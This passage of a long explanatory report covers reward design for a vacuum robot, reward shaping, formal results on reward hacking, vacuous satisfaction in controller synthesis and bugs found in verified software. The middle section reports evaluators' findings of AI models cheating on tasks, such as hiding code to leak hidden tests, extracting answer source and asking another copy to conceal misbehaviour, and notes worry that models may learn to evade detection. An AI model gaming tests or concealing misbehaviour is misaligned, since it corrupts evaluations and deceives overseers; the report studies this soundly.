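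A robot can score still higher if it sucks up the dirt in A, carries it to B and dumps it on the dirt already there before sucking again. If it then keeps dumping and sucking up both units, its total is 1 + 499 × 2 = 999. No robot can do better, because it has to dump a unit before collecting it again, so it can collect each unit at most on every other step, or 500 times. It cannot collect the second unit before step 3, which limits that one to 499 times. By this measure, the best possible robot makes square B dirtier before cleaning it for the first time.

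The 2010 chapter's alternative is to give one point for each clean square at each step. If we count the squares after each action, the honest robot earns one point for each of its first two steps and two points for each of the other 998, or 1,998 in total. The dumping robot earns the same points for the first three steps. After that it earns one point each time it dumps and two each time it sucks, for a total of 1,499.

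| Robot | Units of dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares and never dumps | 2 | 1,998 |
| Collects both units, then keeps dumping and sucking | 998 | 1,499 |
| Dumps A's dirt in B first, then keeps sucking and dumping | 999 | 1,499 |

The new measure reverses the ranking, but the dumping robot still gets about three quarters of the honest robot's points. With the dumping robot, the whole floor is clean about half the time, so an owner who checked only occasionally might take a while to notice anything odd.

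Russell and Norvig conclude that, in general, a measure should describe what we want in the environment, not how we think the agent should behave. For the vacuum robot, that means measuring how clean the floor is rather than how much dirt the robot sucks up. Their 1995 footnote explains that somebody might choose the worse measure anyway because weighing the collected dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

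### A robot that cannot dump

*The Vacuum World*, an early simulation written in the programming language Lisp, uses nearly the same measure, but its robot can't gain points by dumping dirt and collecting it again. According to the comment in the code, the robot gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses one point for each step, and loses 1,000 if it does not return home. It can only suck, move forward, turn and shut itself off, so it has no way to put dirt back on the floor.

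The code does not quite match the comment. It counts the pieces of dirt in the robot's container at the time of scoring. As long as the robot can't dump dirt, both measures give the same number. If a programmer added a dump action, the comment's measure would reward the robot for collecting the same piece again and again. The code's measure would not, because after dumping a piece and sucking it up again, the robot has the same amount of dirt in its container and has lost two points for the two steps.

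The code's measure would then have a different fault. A robot that emptied its container into a dustbin would lose 100 points for every piece of dirt it threw away. If it could bring in dirt from outside, it would earn 100 points for each piece, like the agent in the 1995 footnote.

So whether a measure is safe depends on what the agent can do, and anyone who gives an agent a new action should examine the measure again. When the 2010 textbook claims that no agent can beat the simple two-square robot, it specifies that the only available actions are Left, Right and Suck. A designer can check every action of such a robot, but this is much harder for a software agent that can write and run its own programs.

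### Rewards that cancel out

A designer may still want to reward sucking up dirt, because it gives the robot an early sign of progress. Designers often add small rewards like this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which added rewards are harmless.

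Their solution is to charge the agent for undoing its progress. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in that number. (This capital Φ has nothing to do with the environment assumption φ.) When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

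For the vacuum robot, let Φ be minus the number of units of dirt on the floor, and let γ be 1, so there is no discounting. Sucking up two units raises Φ from −2 to 0 and earns two points. Dumping them again loses two points, so dumping the dirt and sucking it back up earns nothing. Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel, and the total is the final potential minus the initial one. This total can never exceed 2, however often the robot dumps its dirt.

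Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward to any existing reward does not change which behaviours are optimal. With γ below 1, the reason is short. The added rewards, each discounted according to when it arrives, sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so the addition changes the total for every behaviour by the same amount. In a set of lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) derives the same result from the equations for optimal behaviour and notes that the addition also preserves near-optimal behaviours. Without discounting, the result requires that the process is certain to end and that the final state has a potential of zero.

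The condition is also necessary, because any other kind of added reward makes the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one environment. In a particular environment, other changes may still be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve optimal behaviour.

Klassen's example is a bicycle that loses one point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal to its right. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for each move to the right. Going right and then back left now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle gains more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the way, each move to the left costs an extra three points, and the same loop loses two. Klassen quotes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their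 simulated cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away.

However, a potential can't replace a good measure. The added rewards come to the same total whatever the agent does, so a robot that received only those rewards would have no reason to clean. With γ at 0.99, a robot that never touches the two units of dirt receives 0.02 points at each step, for a discounted total of 2. A robot that cleans without dumping also gets 2. The designer first needs a sound measure, such as points for clean squares, and can then add rewards for sucking up dirt without distorting it.

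### When can a proxy be gamed?

Dirt collected is a proxy for what the owner wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked in general when improving a proxy can make things worse. They compare two reward functions, which we can think of as the proxy and the true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are policies π and π′ in the set such that

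J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Policy π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

The dumping robot and the honest robot form such a pair. The two measures, dirt collected and clean squares, are hackable even if the robot can't dump. A robot that cleans A at once and never visits B collects one unit of dirt and earns 1,000 points for clean squares. A robot that wanders until the last three steps and then cleans both squares collects two units but earns only four points. Removing the dump action made dirt collected a much safer measure, but it still doesn't reward speed.

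Skalse and colleagues also use the example of a cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room is really worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the order of two results, though it sometimes gives equal scores to unequal ones. A proxy that counts all rooms equally is also unhackable if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

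These proxies are safe only because the robot has just eight policies, one for each set of rooms to clean. Suppose it can also choose at random. One policy always cleans the attic and has a one-in-ten chance of cleaning the bedroom, so it averages 1.1 points on both the true reward and the proxy that leaves out the kitchen. Another always cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which earns one point on the proxy and two on the true reward. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

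The main theorem shows that if the set contains all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. So if the proxy gives two policies the same value when their true values differ, a small random change can make the proxy favor the worse one. The same result holds for the set of near-optimal policies and for the set of nearly deterministic ones. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither gives every policy the same value nor copies the true ranking.

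Adding a reward based on a potential shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies and is one of the few changes allowed under the theorem.

The theorem does not imply that an agent will game its proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts behaviour with a low proxy score but a high true score, which training is unlikely to discover. For example, they consider a robot very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also report that in one set of experiments with deliberately imperfect proxies, training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

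A looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. By that threshold, dumping counts as hacking if the base policy is the honest cleaner, because dumping's true reward is 1,499 and the cleaner's is 1,998, but not if the base policy is to do nothing. The looser definition makes positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove, under its own assumptions, that an optimal policy for a repaired reward does no worse than the base policy, which is a useful guarantee if the base policy is good.

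### What "clean floor" leaves out

Russell and colleagues recommend that the requirement focus on the cleanliness of the floor, and the two-square scores support this. But a clean floor is itself a proxy for what the family wants. Russell and Norvig suggest a penalty for electricity and noise, which the simple score omits, but neither score would save the earring. A robot could also keep the floor clean by shutting the family out of the room. A score that stops after 1,000 steps also gives the robot no reason to avoid draining its battery or wearing out its motor by then.

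The textbook also compares two agents that achieve the same average cleanliness. One works steadily but never cleans very well, while the other cleans thoroughly in bursts and rests for long stretches in between. On the two-square floor, the first might keep one square clean and the other dirty for all 1,000 steps. The second might have both clean for 500 steps and both dirty for the other 500. Each earns 1,000 points. Someone who expects guests would presumably prefer the second, provided the floor is clean when they arrive, while someone whose baby always needs one clean place to crawl might prefer the first. Russell and Norvig compare this to the choice between an economy in which everyone lives in moderate poverty and one in which some live in plenty and others are very poor, and they leave the answer to the reader.

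A designer can extend the measure as such cases appear, but the theorem on hackable proxies suggests that this work may never end. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for everything else people value, and that the two will invariably be hackable. They conclude that either reward functions would have to encode broad human values, which may be intractable, or designers should consider methods that do not maximise a reward. When a reward is learned from human feedback, they advise using it to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. Because their definition is so strict, their argument seems to support caution better than it supports the claim that every narrow reward will lead to harm.

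### Would a capable agent know what was meant?

Even a robot capable enough to understand perfectly what its owner wants could dump its dirt if it chose its actions by a score that counts only dirt. Its understanding would make a difference only if its designers gave it some role in the choice, for example by building an agent that is uncertain of its objective and tries to learn what people want.

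The objection is stronger for today's AI agents than it was in 1995, because they have learned from much human writing and take instructions in ordinary language. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program can check. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* notes that such training can lead to tactics like finding a hidden answer key.

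METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen this repeatedly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher detected rate of cheating for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

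The cheating made it nearly impossible to measure the model's ability. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but removes all the data for several of the informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The dumping robot's score is ambiguous in the same way, because the robot has collected either 998 units or 2, depending on whether dirt counts again after being dumped.

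METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so its review is less likely to have softened them much. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own documentation, quoted in Buntz (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

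None of this proves that the model knew what the testers wanted and did something else. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence cheating rates, so some attempts may have come from unclear instructions. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and concealment is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what people would accept.

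Other results support the objection. IT Brew reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating. The next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, had 39%, and Grok had 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create the benchmark, told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem effectively. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports lower figures from tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its score in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

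Claude Opus 5.5 has quite different rates in the two sets of results, so the rates depend as much on the test as on the model. Still, the gaps between models within each test are large. They suggest that developers can train a capable agent to do mostly what people mean, but that ability alone does not ensure this.

Low rates are also harder to interpret than high ones. An outside test that finds cheating in 0.8% of cases can't by itself show whether the model rarely cheats or cheats more often without being caught. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. Mazeika likewise warns that training can inadvertently teach models to hide misbehavior.

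It is also unclear how far ability at checkable tasks extends to judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at tasks such as coding but remained weaker where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is only indirect evidence against the objection, because designing a good evaluation is much harder than knowing that an owner wants the floor to stay clean.

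## Can an agent meet its specification by breaking its own assumptions?

An agent can make "if φ then ψ" true either by bringing about ψ or by making φ false. At Warsaw a storm and a lopsided landing made the assumption false, and on Wi-Fi networks an attacker did. An agent that acts on its surroundings may be able to make its own assumption false. Logicians call it vacuous satisfaction when a system meets "if φ then ψ" only because φ is false.

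*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares an agent that breaks its own assumptions to a coach who promises a team's owners that it will win a match, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### Building a controller from a formula

The problem is easiest to see in reactive synthesis, where an algorithm builds the controller. An engineer writes φ and ψ, and the algorithm searches for a controller that makes "if φ then ψ" true however the environment behaves, or reports that none exists. It treats the search as an endless game in which the environment moves and the controller responds in each round. The controller wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the formula. Because the algorithm looks for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, a controller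 it finds needs no separate proof.

Because the runs are infinite, a typical condition is that something happens infinitely often. The usual language for such conditions is temporal logic, where G stands for "always" and F for "eventually", so GF p means that at every moment, p will eventually hold. The condition sets no deadline for p, so no finite stretch of a run can violate it.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, work with formulas of the form

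(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

where ∧ means "and". If the environment meets each of its conditions infinitely often, the system must meet each of its own infinitely often. Engineers call this class of specifications GR(1), and they use it mainly because it is fast. The time needed for synthesis from full temporal logic is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes, whereas for GR(1) the effort grows only with the square of the number of states. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) mentions several tools that implement it. According to Klein (2011), in *Topics in Formal Synthesis and Modeling*, the method gave engineers their first real hardware components synthesised automatically from high-level temporal specifications, including a design for a data bus of the chip company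 ARM. Others have used it for robot controllers.

### The robot in the doorway

Suppose a vacuum robot works in a room with one door and can clean the floor only while the room is empty. In each round the people move first. Then the robot waits at its dock, cleans, or parks in the doorway, and nobody can get past it while it is parked there. Let "leave" be the event that the last person walks out, and "clean" the event that the robot finishes the floor. The specification is

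GF leave → GF clean

If people leave again and again, the floor gets clean again and again. The assumption that people leave is necessary, because no robot could clean the room if they never did. The designer presumably has in mind a robot that waits at its dock until the room is empty and then cleans. If people leave infinitely often, this robot cleans infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula.

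Suppose a robot drives to the doorway in the first round and stays there. The people move first, so the last person may walk out before the robot arrives. After that, nobody inside can get out, and nobody outside can come in and leave again. So "leave" happens at most once, which makes GF leave false and the formula true, even though the robot never cleans. This holds whatever the people do, which is all the algorithm has to guarantee.

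*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a very similar case. A robot's designer assumes that a door is open again and again, and also that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stands there forever, the door stays shut, the first assumption fails, and the robot can meet its specification without carrying out its mission.

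Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze three cells wide and two high, with walls that force both through the middle column. The controlled robot must repeatedly visit the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. A standard tool, slugs, produced a controller that lets the other robot go up through the middle column, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there, so the other robot can never visit that corner again. The standard algorithm blocked the other robot in all five mazes of this kind. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the rules so that the other robot could jump over the first, blocking became impossible, and the same algorithm found controllers that carry out the task.

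Ehlers and colleagues trace the blocking to how the algorithm searches for winning moves. It builds up the set of positions from which the controller can win, and prefers the moves it found earliest. A position in which the environment has no legal move left counts as a win at once, so the algorithm finds it in the first pass. A blocked door therefore counts as a win just as a clean floor does. The algorithm also looks for places where the robot may wait for the environment to act, but it doesn't distinguish between waiting for a door that can open and waiting for one that the robot itself is holding shut.

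### Ranking the outcomes differently

One could change what counts as a win. Bloem and colleagues give three rankings of the possible outcomes, shown below for the doorway. Only the order within a column matters.

| Outcome | Plain formula | Ranking that favours the guarantee | Ranking that favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep leaving, floor keeps getting clean | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| People keep leaving, floor does not | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
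| People do not keep leaving, floor keeps getting clean | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain formula, the only bad outcome is that people keep leaving and the floor stays dirty. In the last column, blocking is the worst outcome, so a lazy robot that lets people out is better than one that blocks them.

But a new ranking doesn't help if the algorithm compares controllers only by their worst case. If the people never leave, the waiting robot can't clean either, so it scores the same as the blocking robot in every column. Its advantage appears only when we compare the two case by case. In the second and third rankings, it never does worse than the blocking robot, whatever the people do, and sometimes does better. Bloem and colleagues discuss methods that choose strategies by this kind of comparison, but the purpose there is to get a system to keep trying when it can't be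 sure of success.

GR(1) tools contain a partial safeguard. Under their stricter reading of "if … then", a controller loses if it breaks a step-by-step rule before the environment has broken one. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a system that must grant every request in the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming and that the environment never repeats a request before getting a grant. If the system grants nothing, the environment is stuck after one request, so requests stop coming and the assumption fails. The stricter reading rules this out because the system misses its deadline first. But if the grant only has to come eventually, the system never misses a deadline, so it can again meet its specification by granting nothing. The doorway specification has no deadline either. Requiring the robot to clean within ten rounds of each departure would make the blocking robot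 clean at most once, since nobody leaves a second time.

### Assumptions the agent cannot break

Another repair is to change φ. Klein, in work with Amir Pnueli published in 2010, called an environment "well separated" if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions. The test is a modified game in which the controller's only goal is to make φ fail. If the controller can't win, the environment is well separated. In the doorway game the robot wins by parking, so the environment is not well separated. Klein wanted the condition for a different reason. A popular shortcut in GR(1) synthesis sometimes reported that no controller existed when one did, and he proved that this can't happen if the environment is well separated. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann had already required something similar of every assumption, warning that a system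 can otherwise satisfy its specification vacuously.

The fault seems to be widespread. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, checked 79 specifications and called it "a common problem". They also showed how to compute a minimal set of assumptions that cause it. The user guide to Spectra, a synthesis tool from Tel Aviv University, has an example with five assumptions about a cargo robot, two of which are enough to cause the fault. The first is that the robot finds a station again and again, and the second is that its station sensor does not change while the motor is stopped. Any controller can make the first assumption fail by keeping the motor stopped between stations.

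For the doorway, the designer could weaken the assumption to

GF (leave ∨ robot in doorway)

where ∨ means "or". A robot that parks in the doorway now makes φ true, so it owes a clean floor and violates the specification by not cleaning. A robot that stays away from the doorway still has to clean only if people keep leaving. The controller can no longer force φ to fail, because whenever it stops blocking the door for good, the people are free to come and go.

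This repair doesn't change the synthesis algorithm, but the designer has to rewrite φ for every way the robot could interfere. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases "can be numerous and hard to find". A tool can find them within the model, and *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a related analysis that computes the positions from which the system could break a safety assumption. But if the real robot can also jam the lock and the model omits this, no check on the formula will reveal it.

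### Controllers that keep the assumption satisfiable

Majumdar and colleagues leave φ alone and restrict the controller. They require that after every finite part of a run, the environment can still go on in a way that satisfies its assumptions. Let L be the set of infinite runs possible with a given controller, A the set of runs that satisfy φ, and pfx(X) the set of all finite beginnings of runs in X. The controller is "non-conflicting" if

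pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A)

Every beginning that can occur must be the beginning of a run that satisfies φ. Once the robot has parked in the doorway for good, no continuation satisfies φ, so the blocking robot fails this condition. The waiting robot passes, and so does a robot that drives through the doorway on its way to another room, because a run can still satisfy φ after the door has been blocked for a while.

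Synthesis keeps the same asymptotic complexity but takes longer in practice. Majumdar and colleagues report that their algorithm was about ten times slower than the standard one on the taller mazes. On the largest of these, it took 201 seconds instead of 21 and produced a controller with 5,799 states instead of 64. On the widest maze, the time rose from under a second to 32 seconds. They point out that the standard algorithm's speed matters little if its controllers win only by blocking. A similar method that Ehlers and colleagues built for robots in 2015 took 464 seconds on a 32-by-32 maze, compared with 28 for the standard method. Synthesis runs only once, at design time, so these longer times would be acceptable for many robots.

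A greater weakness is that the definition requires only that φ remain possible to satisfy. Suppose the robot always blocks the doorway except during one round at three each morning. The people could leave one night and return the next, forever, so φ remains satisfiable and the robot is non-conflicting. If they sleep through those rounds instead, φ fails and the robot doesn't have to clean. Majumdar and colleagues concede that they assume a "maximally flexible" environment. In their maze, the other robot might need to return to a corner to recharge before it could use the route left open for it. There may also be no non-conflicting controller, and they leave the search for a least harmful controller to future work.

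Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, address both repairs. They synthesise controllers that never prevent any assumption from coming true, and offer quick ways to detect specifications where this matters.

Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a synthesised system: it should be correct, do as well as possible even when the assumptions fail, keep trying when success is uncertain, and help the environment meet the assumptions. None of the eleven approaches in their survey meets all four. One approach synthesises the system and its environment together, so that each works with any version of the other that meets its own specification. This suits two software components better than a robot and a family, because a family can't be synthesised. Another has the controller call a human before failure becomes unavoidable,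 so it works only if a human is available.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A proof about a finished system can also be vacuous without anybody blocking anything. The assumptions may contradict each other, or the event that triggers the requirement may never occur. Take the requirement that whenever someone presses a button, the robot eventually cleans:

G (press → F clean)

If the engineer who modelled the house forgot to include button presses in the model, a model checker will report that the requirement holds, even for a robot with no motor.

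Beer and colleagues treated the detection of such cases, known as vacuity detection, in papers of 1997 and 2001. The idea is to ask whether some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. To test the part "F clean", replace it with "false", which gives

G (press → false)

This formula means that nobody ever presses the button. If the model checker reports that it holds too, the original requirement held vacuously. One replacement is enough because "false" is the hardest consequence to satisfy, so a formula that holds with "false" would hold with any other consequence. If the new formula fails, the model checker produces a run in which someone presses the button. Since the original requirement holds, the robot cleans in that run, and the engineer can inspect it to see how the robot meets the requirement.

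Replacing "press" with "true" tests the other part. The formula then means that the robot cleans again and again, whether or not anyone presses the button. If that holds, the button makes no difference, but the owner may not mind if the robot cleans every night. A vacuous result is therefore a reason to check the model and the requirement, but someone still has to decide whether anything is wrong.

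The same check detects contradictory assumptions, because "if φ then false" holds in every run if φ can never be true. It also detects the blocking robot, since people leave only finitely often in every run that robot allows. But it would miss a robot that behaves well until someone stays in the room for more than an hour, after which it parks in the doorway for good. If people always leave within the hour, φ is true and the robot cleans, so the specification does not hold vacuously. Ruling out this robot requires the stronger condition of Majumdar and colleagues, which applies after every finite part of a run.

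### Agents that learn

The assumption φ and the goal ψ affect an agent trained by trial and error only if someone builds them into its score. A robot that earns points for clean squares gains nothing by blocking the door, since the floor stays dirty. A designer might think it fair to leave cases where the assumption failed out of the score, but then blocking the door can raise the robot's score.

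Suppose the owner counts only the days on which the family went out, and scores the robot by the share of those days on which it finished the floor. The floor is too muddy to finish on one day in ten. A robot that always waits at its dock scores nine out of ten. A robot that blocks the doorway on the muddy day keeps the family home, so that day isn't counted and it scores nine out of nine. It could learn to do this without representing the assumption, if it happened to stop in the doorway on a few muddy days during training and its score went up. Counting every day would remove the gain, but the robot would then lose points whenever the family chose to stay in, and might learn to drive them out.

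Majumdar and colleagues also prove that whether a controller is non-conflicting is not a property of single runs, so no rewriting of the formula can capture it. This seems to limit any score calculated from what happened. If everyone stays on the sofa all day and the robot stays at its dock, the record looks the same whether or not the robot would have rushed to the doorway as soon as somebody stood up. To find out, testers would have to get up and try to use the doorway.

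The repairs from synthesis are harder to apply here because they need a model of what the agent can do to its environment. Nayak (2026) notes in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that guarantees for controllers of physical systems rely in practice on assumptions about how the controller interacts with its environment. For example, a robot trained on recordings made before it arrived depends on the assumption that people will keep living as they did then. If they start propping the door open for it, or stop eating in the room it cleans, its presence has made that assumption false, even though it never learned to block anything.

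## Where do the faults in verified software turn up?

The failures described so far were found one at a time, through accidents, attacks and small examples, so they don't show which kinds of fault are common. Several people have searched more systematically for bugs in verified software, namely servers, a compiler, a compression library and cryptographic code. None of these is an agent, but their proofs have the same form, "if φ then ψ".

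### What a proof has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything a proof relies on but does not prove. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides it into the specification (including assumptions about the environment), the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware on which the program runs. For the two-square vacuum robot, the trusted computing base would include the five parts of φ, the compiler that translates the robot's rule into machine code, and whoever checked the table of eight cases.

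Developers can shrink the trusted computing base by proving more, but proofs take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who has worked on both proofs and testing, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Re-verifying it after adding one feature took about a person-year. Most projects therefore prove the most intricate part and connect it to the network and the disk with ordinary code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, adds that even developers who verified every component would find mismatches between them.

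A fault in verified software can be a false assumption, a wrong or missing requirement, or an error in the tools that check the proof. If a proof relies on unverified code, a bug in that code makes one of the proof's assumptions false. If users rely on the code but no proof does, the fault is a missing requirement, because nobody stated what the code had to do.

### A packet that arrives twice

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. They read the code, and they ran the systems while a testing program duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also spent more than eight months searching specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate.

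They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, two in specifications and three in verification tools. None were in the verified protocols.

One of the shim bugs was in Chapar, which is meant to guarantee causal consistency. This means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Suppose clients A, B and C each use a different server, and the servers send each other updates.

1. A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
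2. B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to C's server.
4. C reads `key-effect` and gets "Reply", then reads `key` and gets "NA".

C can see the reply but not the request that prompted it. Before a server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on, which stops updates from taking effect too early. An old update passes this check, so the server overwrites "Request" with "NA".

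The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, duplicate and reorder packets. As with KRACK, the trouble started with a message that arrived twice. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold. They were right about the theorem, but UDP does not guarantee those properties.

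The other ten shim bugs also came from false assumptions. Verdi, for example, erased the old copy of its data on disk before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven bugs could make servers crash or hang, which is particularly bad in systems meant to survive crashes. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

Despite the absence of protocol bugs, one of Verdi's crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from verified source. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that lists the missing entries called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof covered what the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

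### Compilers, runtimes and processors

Many proofs assume that a compiler translates the program correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this assumption with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

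One of them was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. At the time, the proof did not cover the front end, which does the early steps of translation. Csmith exposed six bugs there that silently produced wrong code. In one, CompCert mistranslated

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. CompCert's code returned 0.

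Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has 16 bits for an offset, enough for −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, and CompCert used an offset of −44,432. The assembler, the program that turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. Yang and colleagues describe this as a gap in the specification of the processor. In this report's terms, it was a false assumption about the machine, and the six front-end bugs were false assumptions about unverified code. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

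Csmith found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler tested, where most optimisation takes place, but none in that part of CompCert. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had caused trouble in the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

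Proofs also rely on the runtime, the support code that a programming language supplies to every program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a search for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

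The blogger gave the code to Anthropic's Claude after removing the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that test software for failures using huge numbers of altered inputs. In about 19 hours, they ran the code 105,823,818 times and found one memory fault in the Lean runtime but none in the code generated from lean-zip.

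To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. In a 156-byte ZIP file, the stated size of the contents can be 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 gives 2<sup>64</sup> + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes but reads the file as if it had room for 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, so the data can overwrite other parts of memory. This is the same kind of overflow as in Bentley's binary search. The Lean bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

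### Requirements that nobody wrote

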